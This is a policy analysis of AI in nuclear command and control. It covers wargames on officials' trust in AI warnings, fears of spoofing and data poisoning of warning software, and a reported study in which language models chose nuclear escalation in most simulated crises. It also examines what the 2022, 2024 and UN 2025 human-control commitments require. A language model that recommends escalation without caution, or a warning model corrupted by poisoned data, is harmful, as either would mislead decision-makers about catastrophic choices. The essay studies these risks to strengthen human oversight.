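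Time pressure makes it harder to get either judgement right. A president has minutes rather than the seconds the participants had, but also has far more to take in. In a Taiwan crisis exercise described by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the organisers offered experts a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military actions and explained the likely consequences. The experts immediately asked how it worked and wanted to compare its advice with advice from the people around the table. Those are the right questions for a crisis that lasts days, but a president with seven minutes would have to skip most of them or miss the deadline.

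### Do advisers trust it too little?

Senior people in a discussion seem to behave differently from survey participants under time pressure. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of AI in nuclear command by the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, for the State Department. The study brought together senior American officials and AI researchers, and used interviews, panel discussions, two workshops and a table-top exercise. In the exercise, players advised a leader during a crisis between four fictional countries. Each stage added more AI, first in separate systems, then to fuse their data, then to support decisions and finally to choose targets. One round simulated attacks on the decision-support software.

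The players discounted the AI's information and trusted human sources more. Wehsener and colleagues call this perhaps the most pronounced result, but they did not measure the difference in trust. Some players explained that leaders have learned how much to doubt a human source but not how much to doubt an algorithm. Others replied that people probably overrate intelligence reports from human sources. Data poisoning was a major fear, especially when a single system combined several streams of data. Players suggested going back to the last trusted dataset after a suspected breach, but asked whether anyone could do that.

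The officials and the researchers distrusted the software for different reasons. The researchers asked whether the systems in the game were realistic. The officials could not tell, and distrusted whatever they found hard to understand. Researchers also usually take "explainable" AI to mean technical methods for tracing how a model reached its output, while officials often take it to mean that an expert can come into the room and explain it. Wehsener and colleagues think the results would have been very different without the researchers, who knew which questions to ask.

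The players' skepticism doesn't show that leaders would recognize a spoof. The players doubted AI in general, and someone who doubts all AI warnings will dismiss true ones along with false ones. They recognized this problem and worried that leaders might distrust a system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong. Some were willing to leave the software running during a crisis to test it without relying on it, but that may be hard to do, because an adviser who has seen "attack: 92%" on a screen can't easily ignore it.

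The European Leadership Network points out that the exercise was not specifically experimental, and calls for more wargames that are. CSIS had run one in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They took the side of an imaginary state whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers randomly assigned them to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group learned how capable the rival's AI was. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, ranging from diplomacy to military action. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, and over 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of response.

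CSIS took this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But with about fifteen players in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. It also varied what players knew about the rival's AI, and never gave them false data from their own. Its most useful result for human control may be an incidental one, that diplomatic approaches to the rival were more common among players who did not know what AI it had. Such approaches are a way to get information that no warning system has processed.

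### Information that arrives already processed

In all the experiments, researchers told participants when advice came from AI, but a leader may not know. Wehsener and colleagues note that analysts and policymakers often see only a system's output, and can't see the data behind it or tell whether someone has manipulated that data. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, argues in his article for the Arms Control Association that software far from nuclear command can shape a nuclear decision without the president knowing. For example, one intelligence office might use a language model to draft an assessment and another office might cite it, but by the time it reaches the president, nobody mentions the model. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

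A false intelligence report seems to have nearly set off an American military operation in the spring of 2026. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, which attributes the account to the Department of War, says that an AI-assisted report falsely identified a Chinese ship as carrying components for nuclear weapons and that American forces nearly boarded it. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, a summary of another outlet's report, adds that an analyst had used a chatbot and that American aircraft were reportedly in the air before the error was discovered. Both accounts are second-hand, so their details are uncertain. If they are right, people were in control at every step and still came close to acting on a chatbot's mistake. They discovered this mistake in time, but a missile moves far faster than a ship and would leave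 them less time to discover a similar one.

Checking with another agency may not help if both use the same software. The article that Head Topics summarises warns that American intelligence agencies and armed forces will probably rely on the same underlying models and overlapping data, so that several assessments agree because they share a source. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it removes the variety of outlook that helps people notice what a shared model has missed. This monoculture moves a source towards the bottom row of the table above, even if nobody attacks it.

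How far this has gone in nuclear command is unclear. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) says nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. It reports that some work continues, for instance on the cyber security of nuclear command, but that the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used AI to support analysis and planning in Iran. This is hard to reconcile with Admiral Correll's statement three months earlier that AI was "now integral" to STRATCOM's mission, unless he mostly meant uses such as planning and analysis. Even if Scharre and Depp are right, this is only partly reassuring, because Shanahan expects AI to influence nuclear decisions unnoticed through planning and intelligence analysis.

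AI may still help a leader. CSIS complains that writers on escalation often ignore the calming effect of better information, and Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* goes further and proposes a model that predicts how an adversary will react, as one input for commanders who keep all the authority. It argues that if AI predicts this better than people do, not using it would be irresponsible. That condition is hard to verify, because no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war against which to test the predictions.

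AI is easier to justify when it gives a person an additional source of information, for example by searching commercial satellite images for signs of a launch, than when it merges the existing sources into one verdict.

### Would a machine decide better?

Human judgement is itself subject to bias. In survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found that ordinary biases increased support for nuclear strikes, particularly among people with strongly punitive attitudes. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use when more American soldiers were projected to die.

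In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence*, the best-known test of machines in the same role. Three language models led opposing nuclear-armed states through simulated crises. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, according to Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*. On each turn, a model reflected on the situation, forecast what its opponent would do, and then chose an action. This let Payne compare the models' forecasts with what happened, and their signals with their actions.

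King's College London reported that AI models used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Claude and Gemini in particular treated nuclear weapons as an ordinary option, while GPT-5.2 tended to limit its strikes to military targets. GPT-5.2 and Gemini escalated sharply when they faced a deadline. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) notes in its review of the study that under pressure the models sometimes reduced the violence but never made concessions or withdrew. Common Dreams quoted Payne as finding "little sense of horror or revulsion" in the models' reasoning.

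These models played leaders rather than interpreting sensor data, and nobody tested whether they would notice a spoof, so the results are weak evidence about AI-assisted early warning. The study was small, had no human players for comparison and used models that their makers have since replaced. In War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie praised its design but objected to sweeping conclusions that commentators drew from it, including that AI in military decision systems must create dangerous new paths to escalation. Payne himself told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but he is concerned that such models already advise human strategists.

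Other research suggests that a model's advice depends heavily on how it is set up. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the model's decision. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that simple interventions reduced escalation, and warned against calling the models inherently escalatory. According to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight models that Yasir Atalan, Benjamin Jensen and Ian Reynolds tested on foreign-policy choices recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia.

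Neither people nor current language models are reliably cautious. That is a reason not to hand the decision to a model, but it doesn't show that a person given the same false data would do better.

### What would make human control real

Independent confirmation matters most. At least one person on the emergency call should be able to see infrared and radar data that shared software has not merged, and should give an opinion before seeing the model's assessment. Both aircraft experiments asked people for their own answer first, which may partly explain why most kept it. A line to the rival government is another source of confirmation. In *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, Jensen and Atalan argue that leaders need a way to find out whether an apparent signal reflects official policy, a machine error or manipulation. The rival government may lie, but its answer does not come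 from the spoofed sensors.

A warning display should show uncertainty, but a percentage is not enough. The article summarised by Head Topics describes how, one night in 2011, President Obama's advisers looked at much the same intelligence and disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was in a house in Pakistan. In the article's hypothetical, AI software combines their views into a 63.7% probability, which would have looked precise while hiding what they disagreed about. If an adversary has deceived the warning software, it also calculates its confidence from the false data. It would help the president more to see which sources agree, which of them share data, and which have reported nothing.

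The president also needs time to use that information. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's project thought it paramount that AI in nuclear command should give more time to decide. In Blair's timetable, the duty teams grade the warning between minute 1 and minute 4. Software that did this in one minute would give the president nine minutes to decide instead of seven, provided that the military didn't use the extra two minutes for something else. But no software can make the radars confirm an attack sooner, because the missiles must first come into view. A president gains much more time by being willing to lose the silo missiles and retaliate later from submarines.

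Officers should train with deceptive data, including simulated attacks that look entirely convincing on the fused display and can be recognized as false only by checking another source. If the software is right in every exercise, officers will learn to defer to it. This training needs computers separate from the live warning system to avoid another false alarm like that of November 1979.

Finally, officers need a right to refuse. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can produce the effects of automation bias if its procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of Patriot air-defence units in 2003, whose established practice was to default to the automated settings. Errors by the system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In a warning centre, a right to refuse would let an officer report no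 confidence in an attack that the software rates as certain, without first proving the software wrong. Instructors can test whether officers have this right in practice by running exercises that mix deceptions with simulated real attacks, and counting how often officers overrule the software in each case. Equal rates would mean that officers are guessing or, if both rates are zero, only approving the software's output.

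## What did the 2022 and 2024 statements on human control promise?

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control of every critical step before and after a decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed only that humans should control the decision itself. Neither statement defines human control or requires an independent source of information, which a leader would need to recognise a deception.

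### The 2022 wording

The three Western governments made their promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper of 29 July 2022. They submitted it to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In paragraph 5(vii), they promise "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

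"Informing" is the most far-reaching word, because it extends the promise back to the radars, the duty teams and the advisers on the emergency call. "Executing" extends it forward to the command centre that sends the order and the crews who turn the keys. The clause does not cover the act of deciding itself, presumably because the three governments took it for granted that a president or prime minister would do that.

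The promise covers only "critical" actions, and the paper doesn't explain which actions are critical or who decides. One sensible test is whether an error in the action could change the leader's decision. By that test, software that hides a real missile from an analyst performs a critical action. A government could instead count only the final assessment that reaches the leader. It is even less clear whether the promise covers Shanahan's example of an intelligence assessment drafted by a language model.

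The phrase "human control and involvement" is also vague. An officer who approves a machine's assessment without examining it is involved but hardly in control. The "and" suggests that both are necessary, but a government could argue that the right to approve or reject is enough control.

"Employment" means use, so the promise does not clearly cover changes in alert level. A state might not break it by letting a machine send bomber crews to their aircraft after a false warning.

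The working paper does not mention AI, cyber attack or spoofing. Paragraph 5(vii) begins "Consistent with long-standing policy", so the three governments presented the promise as existing policy.

Two nearby paragraphs are at least as relevant to deception. In paragraph 5(v) the governments say they continue to institute procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". In 5(viii) they offer to work on secure communication channels between the capitals of the nuclear-weapon states. A leader who doubts a warning needs both time and someone to call. Keeping all these commitments would give the three governments much of what makes human control useful against a spoof. But the paper lists them separately, so a government could keep a person at every step and still give that person only seven minutes and a single source of data.

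### The 2024 wording, in English and Chinese

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American summary published that day (White House, 2024). This statement covers only the moment of decision, not what shapes the leader's view of the situation or what happens after he has chosen.

The 2024 statement also requires less than some reports implied. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported for Reuters that the presidents had agreed that human beings and not AI "should make decisions" about nuclear use. The statement requires only human control over the decision, which is looser than requiring a human to make it. A leader with ten seconds to approve or reject a machine's recommendation could claim to control a decision that the machine had in effect already made.

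The nuclear sentence doesn't mention AI either, but its context in the readout makes clear that AI is the subject. It comes in a paragraph about AI, just before the leaders stress the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The Chinese government published two accounts in English the next morning. The formal readout, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), states that the presidents "stressed" the need for human control and omits the sentence on military AI. About three and a half hours later, the ministry's spokesperson issued *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which uses "affirmed", includes that sentence and lists both points among the meeting's "common understandings". The two governments therefore described the commitment in almost the same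 way, and the differences between the Chinese accounts seem too small to reveal a disagreement.

One clause in the original Chinese readout, which Han and Yang reported for Xinhua, the state news agency, is slightly more ambiguous than the official English. It can mean maintaining human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as in the official English, or maintaining the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons, which might extend to carrying out a launch order. The first, narrower reading is safer because the ministry chose it in both of its English accounts.

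### Five uses of AI under the two texts

Neither text bans AI from nuclear command. The 2022 wording requires human involvement but doesn't exclude machines. When the United States reused it in a later proposal, DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* wrongly described it as keeping AI from having "any involvement" in nuclear use.

The table shows how each text, taken at its ordinary meaning, applies to five possible uses of AI. No government has published an interpretation this detailed.

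| Use of AI | 2022 text (United States, Britain and France) | 2024 text (Biden and Xi) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering radar tracks | Permits it if an operator can check the results; unclear if software discards tracks that nobody sees | Permits it |
| Rating the likelihood of attack | Permits it if officers judge the evidence themselves; unclear if they only pass on the rating; forbids it with no person involved | Permits it |
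| Ranking response options | Permits it if staff control which options reach the leader; unclear if they only approve the machine's list | Permits it, but unclear if the leader has no real chance to choose differently |
| Transmitting an authenticated order | Permits it if people can still check and stop the order; forbids a fully automatic path to launch | Permits it |
| Automatic launch after the leadership is destroyed | Forbids it | Probably forbids it; unclear if a leader switched the system on beforehand |

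What the 2022 text requires of filtering software depends on which actions count as "critical". With Northrop's false-track software, an operator still sees each marked track, which should satisfy the text. If a later version deleted those tracks to save the operator's time, nobody would be involved in rejecting any particular one. That would break the promise if rejecting a track counts as a critical action. The makers could argue that no single track matters much, but that argument would be weak if a deleted track was a real missile.

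The two texts differ most on rating the likelihood of attack. The 2022 text requires human control of this step, because little is more critical to informing a leader. Under the 2024 text, a government could remove every officer from its warning centre, let software rate the threat and telephone the leader, and still comply, because the leader would make the final choice. The 2024 text doesn't oblige a government to accept that a leader whose only information comes from a machine isn't truly in control, though that is a fair objection in principle.

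Ranking options raises a similar problem. Suppose software compares twenty responses and shows the leader the three it ranks highest. The leader chooses freely among those three but never learns of the other seventeen, one of which may have been to wait. The 2022 text seems to require a person to control what goes on the list, since advice informs a decision as much as a radar track does. The 2024 text requires this only if the list is so short and the time so limited that the leader can only say yes.

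Sending orders has depended on computers for decades, and neither text requires a government to remove them. The question is whether a person can still refuse or stop an order after the leader gives it. In the American system, people still format and authenticate the order, which is consistent with the 2022 text. A state that replaced all of these people with software would violate the 2022 text, because nobody would be involved in executing the decision, but not the 2024 text, because the leader would already have decided.

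Both texts seem designed to exclude automatic launch after an attack has killed the leadership. But a leader might switch on such a system during a crisis and claim that switching it on was the decision to launch. The 2024 text does not clearly rule out this claim, but the claim fails under the 2022 text because a machine would still judge that the attack had happened and carry out the launch without any human involvement.

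Alert measures and hidden attacks show the limits of both lists. If an adversary suppresses a real warning, nobody asks the leader to decide anything, so the 2024 text doesn't apply. The 2022 text covers the software that missed the attack, but requires only that people be involved. Spoofed data normally enter at the filtering and rating stages, where the 2024 text doesn't require a person to be present. The 2022 text does, but it doesn't require that person to have another source of information.

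### Legal standing

States submit working papers to a conference for other states to consider. The other NPT members did not sign or vote on this one. Its three sponsors offered to work with others on measures that the conference "could endorse", but the conference ended without agreeing on a final document.

A state can sometimes bind itself without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had done so by publicly announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The court looked for an intention to be bound. "We will maintain" sounds like a commitment, but "consistent with long-standing policy" suggests that the three governments were describing a policy they remained free to change. It would be hard to persuade a court that they meant to give up that freedom in a list of "responsible practices".

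The Lima sentence has even less legal weight. The two governments wrote separate summaries instead of issuing a joint statement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the American readout would state the point "as an agreement", according to the White House transcript. But in the readout the presidents "affirmed" a "need", and neither said his government would do, or refrain from doing, anything in particular.

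Neither text provides for verification. The working paper supports research on verification, but only for disarmament and arms control. Human control would also be hard to check. An inspector who saw an officer at a desk in a warning centre could not tell from that whether the officer had other data to consult or could overrule the software. Governments would be reluctant to show rivals the software.

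Non-binding commitments are common in this field. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), the United States opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and preferred statements about how existing law applies to them. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish research institute on peace and arms control, found no governance framework devoted solely to AI and nuclear weapons. States had discussed the subject only within wider work on AI or on nuclear weapons.

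A non-binding promise can still be useful. Officials in the government that made it can cite it against proposals for more automation, and allies can object if the government breaks it. But it gives a rival that fears automatic launch no new way to check whether that fear is justified.

### How the wording came about

The 2022 promise probably began as American policy. The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out "decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use. The same paragraph describes a process that gives the president "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action", and paragraph 5(v) of the working paper uses almost the same words. Two such close matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The public version of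 the review came out in October 2022, three months after the working paper, but the Pentagon had sent Congress a classified version in March.

The working paper replaced the looser phrase "in the loop" with "human control and involvement". It also changed "decisions by the President" to "sovereign decisions", presumably because a prime minister makes Britain's decision and because Britain and France both insist that their nuclear forces are independent. The reference to ending nuclear use was dropped. That omission matters little in peacetime, but during a war a machine could do great harm by failing to pass on an order to stop.

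Britain had made a similar promise on its own in June 2022, a month before the joint paper. Its government said it would keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. Unlike the joint paper, the British statement explicitly linked AI to nuclear weapons.

The working paper also had a diplomatic purpose. On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France had jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The three Western governments presented their principles as a way of carrying out the January declaration, and called on Russia to stop its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric". The list of responsible practices helped to distinguish them from Russia, and it committed only states that said they already followed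 it.

In February 2023 the United States tried to extend the commitment to other countries. At a summit in The Hague, the State Department presented a draft declaration on military AI for them to endorse. One of its twelve practices repeated the key words of paragraph 5(vii) but replaced "we will" with "States should", which turned a promise by three governments about their own conduct into a recommendation to all states.

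The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which 32 countries had endorsed by 1 November, left out the nuclear clause. It has ten measures and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, explains that many signatories were reluctant to limit nuclear weapons in a way that might seem to legitimise them. So the clause was dropped because some countries objected to the weapons, and there is no sign that any of them wanted machines to control a launch. Depp did not expect the omission to change American policy much, since the Nuclear Posture Review contained the same commitment.

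The remaining measures could still apply to early warning. Two Pentagon officials, including Steene, who had helped to develop the declaration, explain in a commentary that "military AI capabilities" includes decision-support software and the fusion of intelligence and surveillance data (Steene and Jenks, 2023). The declaration asks senior officials to oversee "high-consequence applications", and governments to test their systems rigorously and train users to guard against automation bias. These measures are better safeguards against a spoofed warning model than a requirement for human involvement alone. However, they are non-binding, and a government could argue that the declaration was not meant to cover nuclear warning because its nuclear clause was left out.

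China endorsed human control later. At their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi agreed to work on AI risk but issued no statement about nuclear weapons. In September 2024 a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding text that again called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning nuclear use, but China did not sign it, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Xi affirmed the need for human control two months later in Lima.

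A reporter asked Sullivan whether China had changed its position. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," he replied, and did not elaborate. China may have changed its mind, but the wording had also narrowed, from all actions concerning nuclear use to the decision alone. China may have been willing to accept the narrower version all along, or it may have stayed out of the Seoul text for an unrelated reason.

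### Did fear of deception produce the promises?

Among official statements, the Nuclear Posture Review comes closest to linking human control with spoofing. It states that the United States maintains safeguards against "misinformed, accidental, or unauthorized launch", and the same paragraph ends with the commitment to keep a human in the loop. A launch in response to a spoofed attack would be misinformed, but the paragraph doesn't mention an enemy who falsifies the data. It presents the sensors as part of the protection, because they are "survivable and redundant" and give "high confidence" that the United States will detect an attack and assess it correctly. It adds that the president would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios.

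The same review discusses cyber threats on the previous page, where it calls for "resilient, stress-tested" weapons and command networks. At least in public, the Pentagon therefore treated attacks on its networks as an engineering problem, not as a reason to keep a person in the loop.

Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, warned in May 2023 that military AI could produce information that was inaccurate, lacked context or was "completely made up", and that users might not understand a system's limits. She was talking about machine error and poor design in general, and did not single out nuclear weapons or deliberate deception. Her warning supports better testing as much as it supports keeping a person in control.

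Reassuring other countries was a more common reason. Bonnie Jenkins, an under secretary of state, said of the February 2023 draft that the government wanted rules that would increase "transparency, predictability, & stability". A rival that expects an automatic launch has a reason to keep its forces on high alert, so a credible promise of human control could make both sides safer, even if nobody tried to spoof a sensor.

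Sullivan gave a similar explanation in Lima. He said there was no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. The long-term danger, in his view, was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in these areas. He called human control a "straightforward proposition" to start from. He described nuclear risk reduction as practices that help states avoid "mistake and miscalculation". That could include reacting to false data, but he did not mention spoofing. The topic seems to have been chosen largely because it was easy to agree on.

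The presidents did discuss cyber attacks in Lima. Biden complained about Chinese attacks on civilian infrastructure, and Xi replied that there was no evidence for this and that China was itself a victim. Both governments recorded this exchange separately from the sentence on nuclear weapons. A promise that mentioned cyber attack would have required the two sides to agree on a subject while openly accusing each other over it.

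The texts also refer to political authority and responsibility, though they assume their importance more than they argue for it. The Pentagon's wording refers to "decisions by the President", the British government promised human "political" control, and the working paper calls the three states "responsible custodians" of nuclear weapons. These phrases fit the view that only an accountable leader may order a nuclear strike. None of the officials quoted here made the stronger moral argument that a machine should not choose to kill millions of people even if it would make fewer mistakes than a person.

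Officials may have worried privately about deception. A government has good reason not to admit that an enemy could falsify its missile warnings, since admitting it might frighten its allies and encourage its rivals to try. So the lack of any mention of spoofing in the statements is only weak evidence that the worry played no part. But the argument that spoofing makes human control necessary comes mainly from outside analysts, and the reasons officials gave publicly would apply even to a warning system that nobody could deceive.

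## Have the promises become law, practice or wider agreement?

The United States has written part of the 2022 promise into law, but in terms that are hard to enforce. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded broader human control, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but officials have not named nuclear command as one of its subjects.

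### What American law requires

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024, makes it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards are the working of the weapons, the checks that an order comes from the proper authorities, and the principle that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in AGORA's public archive of AI laws, confirms that Congress enacted the section.

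Section 1638 and the Lima statement cover different steps, although Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described the provision, while the bill was still before Congress, as the policy that Biden and Xi had agreed on in Lima. The Lima statement is about the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the "positive human actions" in section 1638 come after that decision. Neither covers the warnings and advice that come before it, so section 1638 leaves the same gap for spoofed data as the Lima statement.

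Section 1638 is more useful against a forged order, because it protects the checks that would expose one. It also includes advice from Congress, which welcomes some uses of AI, such as modelling how stockpiled weapons would perform, but urges care that AI tools do not make the country's most critical strategic assets more likely to be "compromised". That could cover a cyber attack, though the passage doesn't mention an attacker.

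Nothing in the policy limits it to one year, so it presumably still applies. But a statement of policy normally gives nobody grounds to sue and carries no penalty, and the wording "should not" is weaker than "must not". A 2023 bill that did not pass would have gone further by denying federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control.

In October 2024 the Biden administration adopted a broader rule in a framework on the use of AI for national security. It prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The rule follows the Nuclear Posture Review almost word for word and, unlike section 1638, also covers the warning centre. But a president can rewrite the framework without Congress, so the narrower section 1638 has firmer legal footing.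 It is unclear whether the Trump administration still applies the framework's prohibition.

Later legislation has mostly dealt with military AI in general. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the defence act for 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its adoption. One requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses. Another creates a committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating advanced AI and managing its risks. Drafts of the 2027 act include provisions on autonomous weapons and on buying AI.

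The assessment requirement may matter more to nuclear warning than section 1638. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no such guidance for nuclear command. A standard assessment could fill that gap if the Pentagon applied it to warning software and included tests for spoofing and poisoned data. It might not help at all if officials designed it for office software and exempted classified systems.

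Admiral Correll's statement to Congress in March 2026 is the best recent evidence of what the military intends. Correll, the head of STRATCOM, pledged that AI would not replace human decision-making "critical to advising and executing" presidential directives. Like the 2022 promise, this covers the steps before and after the president's decision. But "advising" suggests the officers who brief the president, while "informing", the word used in 2022, more naturally includes the people who judge the sensor data. The pledge not to "replace" human decision-making is also weak, because it could be kept even if an officer passed on a machine's rating without checking it.

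Correll may not have chosen those words with such distinctions in mind. Still, his written pledge to the body that controls the American military's budget shows that the military kept a version of the 2022 commitment after the change of president. There is no public account of how STRATCOM puts the pledge into practice, for example whether its warning officers must record their own judgement before they see a machine's assessment.

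### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025 on a resolution about AI in nuclear command. Its delegate presented the draft on 30 October to the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly, and stressed that it created no new mechanism and had no budget implications, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command.

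The full UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (title shortened), on 1 December 2025. The resolution demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other states how they implement them, as far as national security allows.

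The General Assembly's demand goes further than either earlier statement because it calls for control over the whole system, which leaves much less room to argue about which actions are "critical". But like them, the resolution neither defines control nor requires an independent source of information. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are also not legally binding, even on the states that vote for them.

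The preamble comes closer than the earlier statements to arguing that deception makes human control necessary. The Assembly worries that AI's technical limitations, including its potential for "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion", could produce misleading outputs and so lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use. It also mentions "induced distortions in decision-making environments". That phrase could describe a leader looking at a spoofed attack, but the Assembly attributes the distortions to AI-driven decision-making and doesn't mention an adversary.

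Switzerland voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on the paragraph about intrusion. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the Swiss delegate said the wording seemed to confuse general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI, and might exaggerate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents.

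The first complaint is partly right. An intruder can alter the output of ordinary software as well as that of a learned model, so the possibility of intrusion is not a reason to control AI in particular. But adversarial inputs and data poisoning exploit the way models learn, and the word "exploitation" could include both. If the paragraph had named them, it would have answered the Swiss objection and made a better case for the demand. The second complaint seems weaker, because the paragraph says only that misleading outputs "could" lead to nuclear use, and a state that launches under attack could act on such an output.

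The preamble oddly attributes the 2022 wording only to France and Britain, although the United States made the promise with them. The United States appears only in the previous paragraph, alongside China, as a party to the narrower Lima statement. The reason is not publicly known. The drafters may have wanted to avoid listing the same country twice, or the Trump administration may not have wanted a Biden-era promise attributed to it. The first explanation is simpler, but it doesn't explain why the drafters kept the United States in the weaker promise instead of the stronger one, unless they were just following the pairing with China.

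### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The nine opponents were six nuclear-armed states, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained. It also summarises the explanations that some of these governments gave.

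| State | Vote | Reported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly takes it up |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None reported |
| China | Abstained | Similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states |
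| Pakistan | Abstained | The text ignored AI risks outside command systems, and differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose |
| India | Abstained | None reported |

The three Western governments that voted against the resolution had already promised much of what it demands, and none of them withdrew that promise, so their votes weren't against human control. Their objection is also accurate, though limited. The resolution mentions benefits of AI only for nuclear disarmament, such as help in verifying it, and leaves out that AI might improve early warning or help to detect an intruder.

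But that objection alone hardly explains a vote against. Switzerland also thought the text should have included more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but it voted in favour. Japan, which relies on American nuclear weapons for protection, abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. Mennesson and Harjani suggest, more plausibly, that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. This one called on them to publish how they keep control of systems they normally say almost nothing about.

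The United States probably had a further reason. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a more general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but opposed this one. Its delegation, quoted by Klare, warned against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI. Britain and France neither opposed that resolution nor abstained on it. They seem to have objected to UN rules about nuclear weapons, while the Trump administration objected to UN rules about AI as well.

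China's abstention is harder to interpret, because Mennesson and Harjani describe its reasoning only as similar to that of the others, who gave two different reasons. China presumably had no objection to the part of the preamble that recorded its joint statement with the United States. It also says it wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, a position a foreign ministry spokesman repeated in 2026. That position is harder to hold on the one subject where the UN might ask China to explain how its nuclear forces work.

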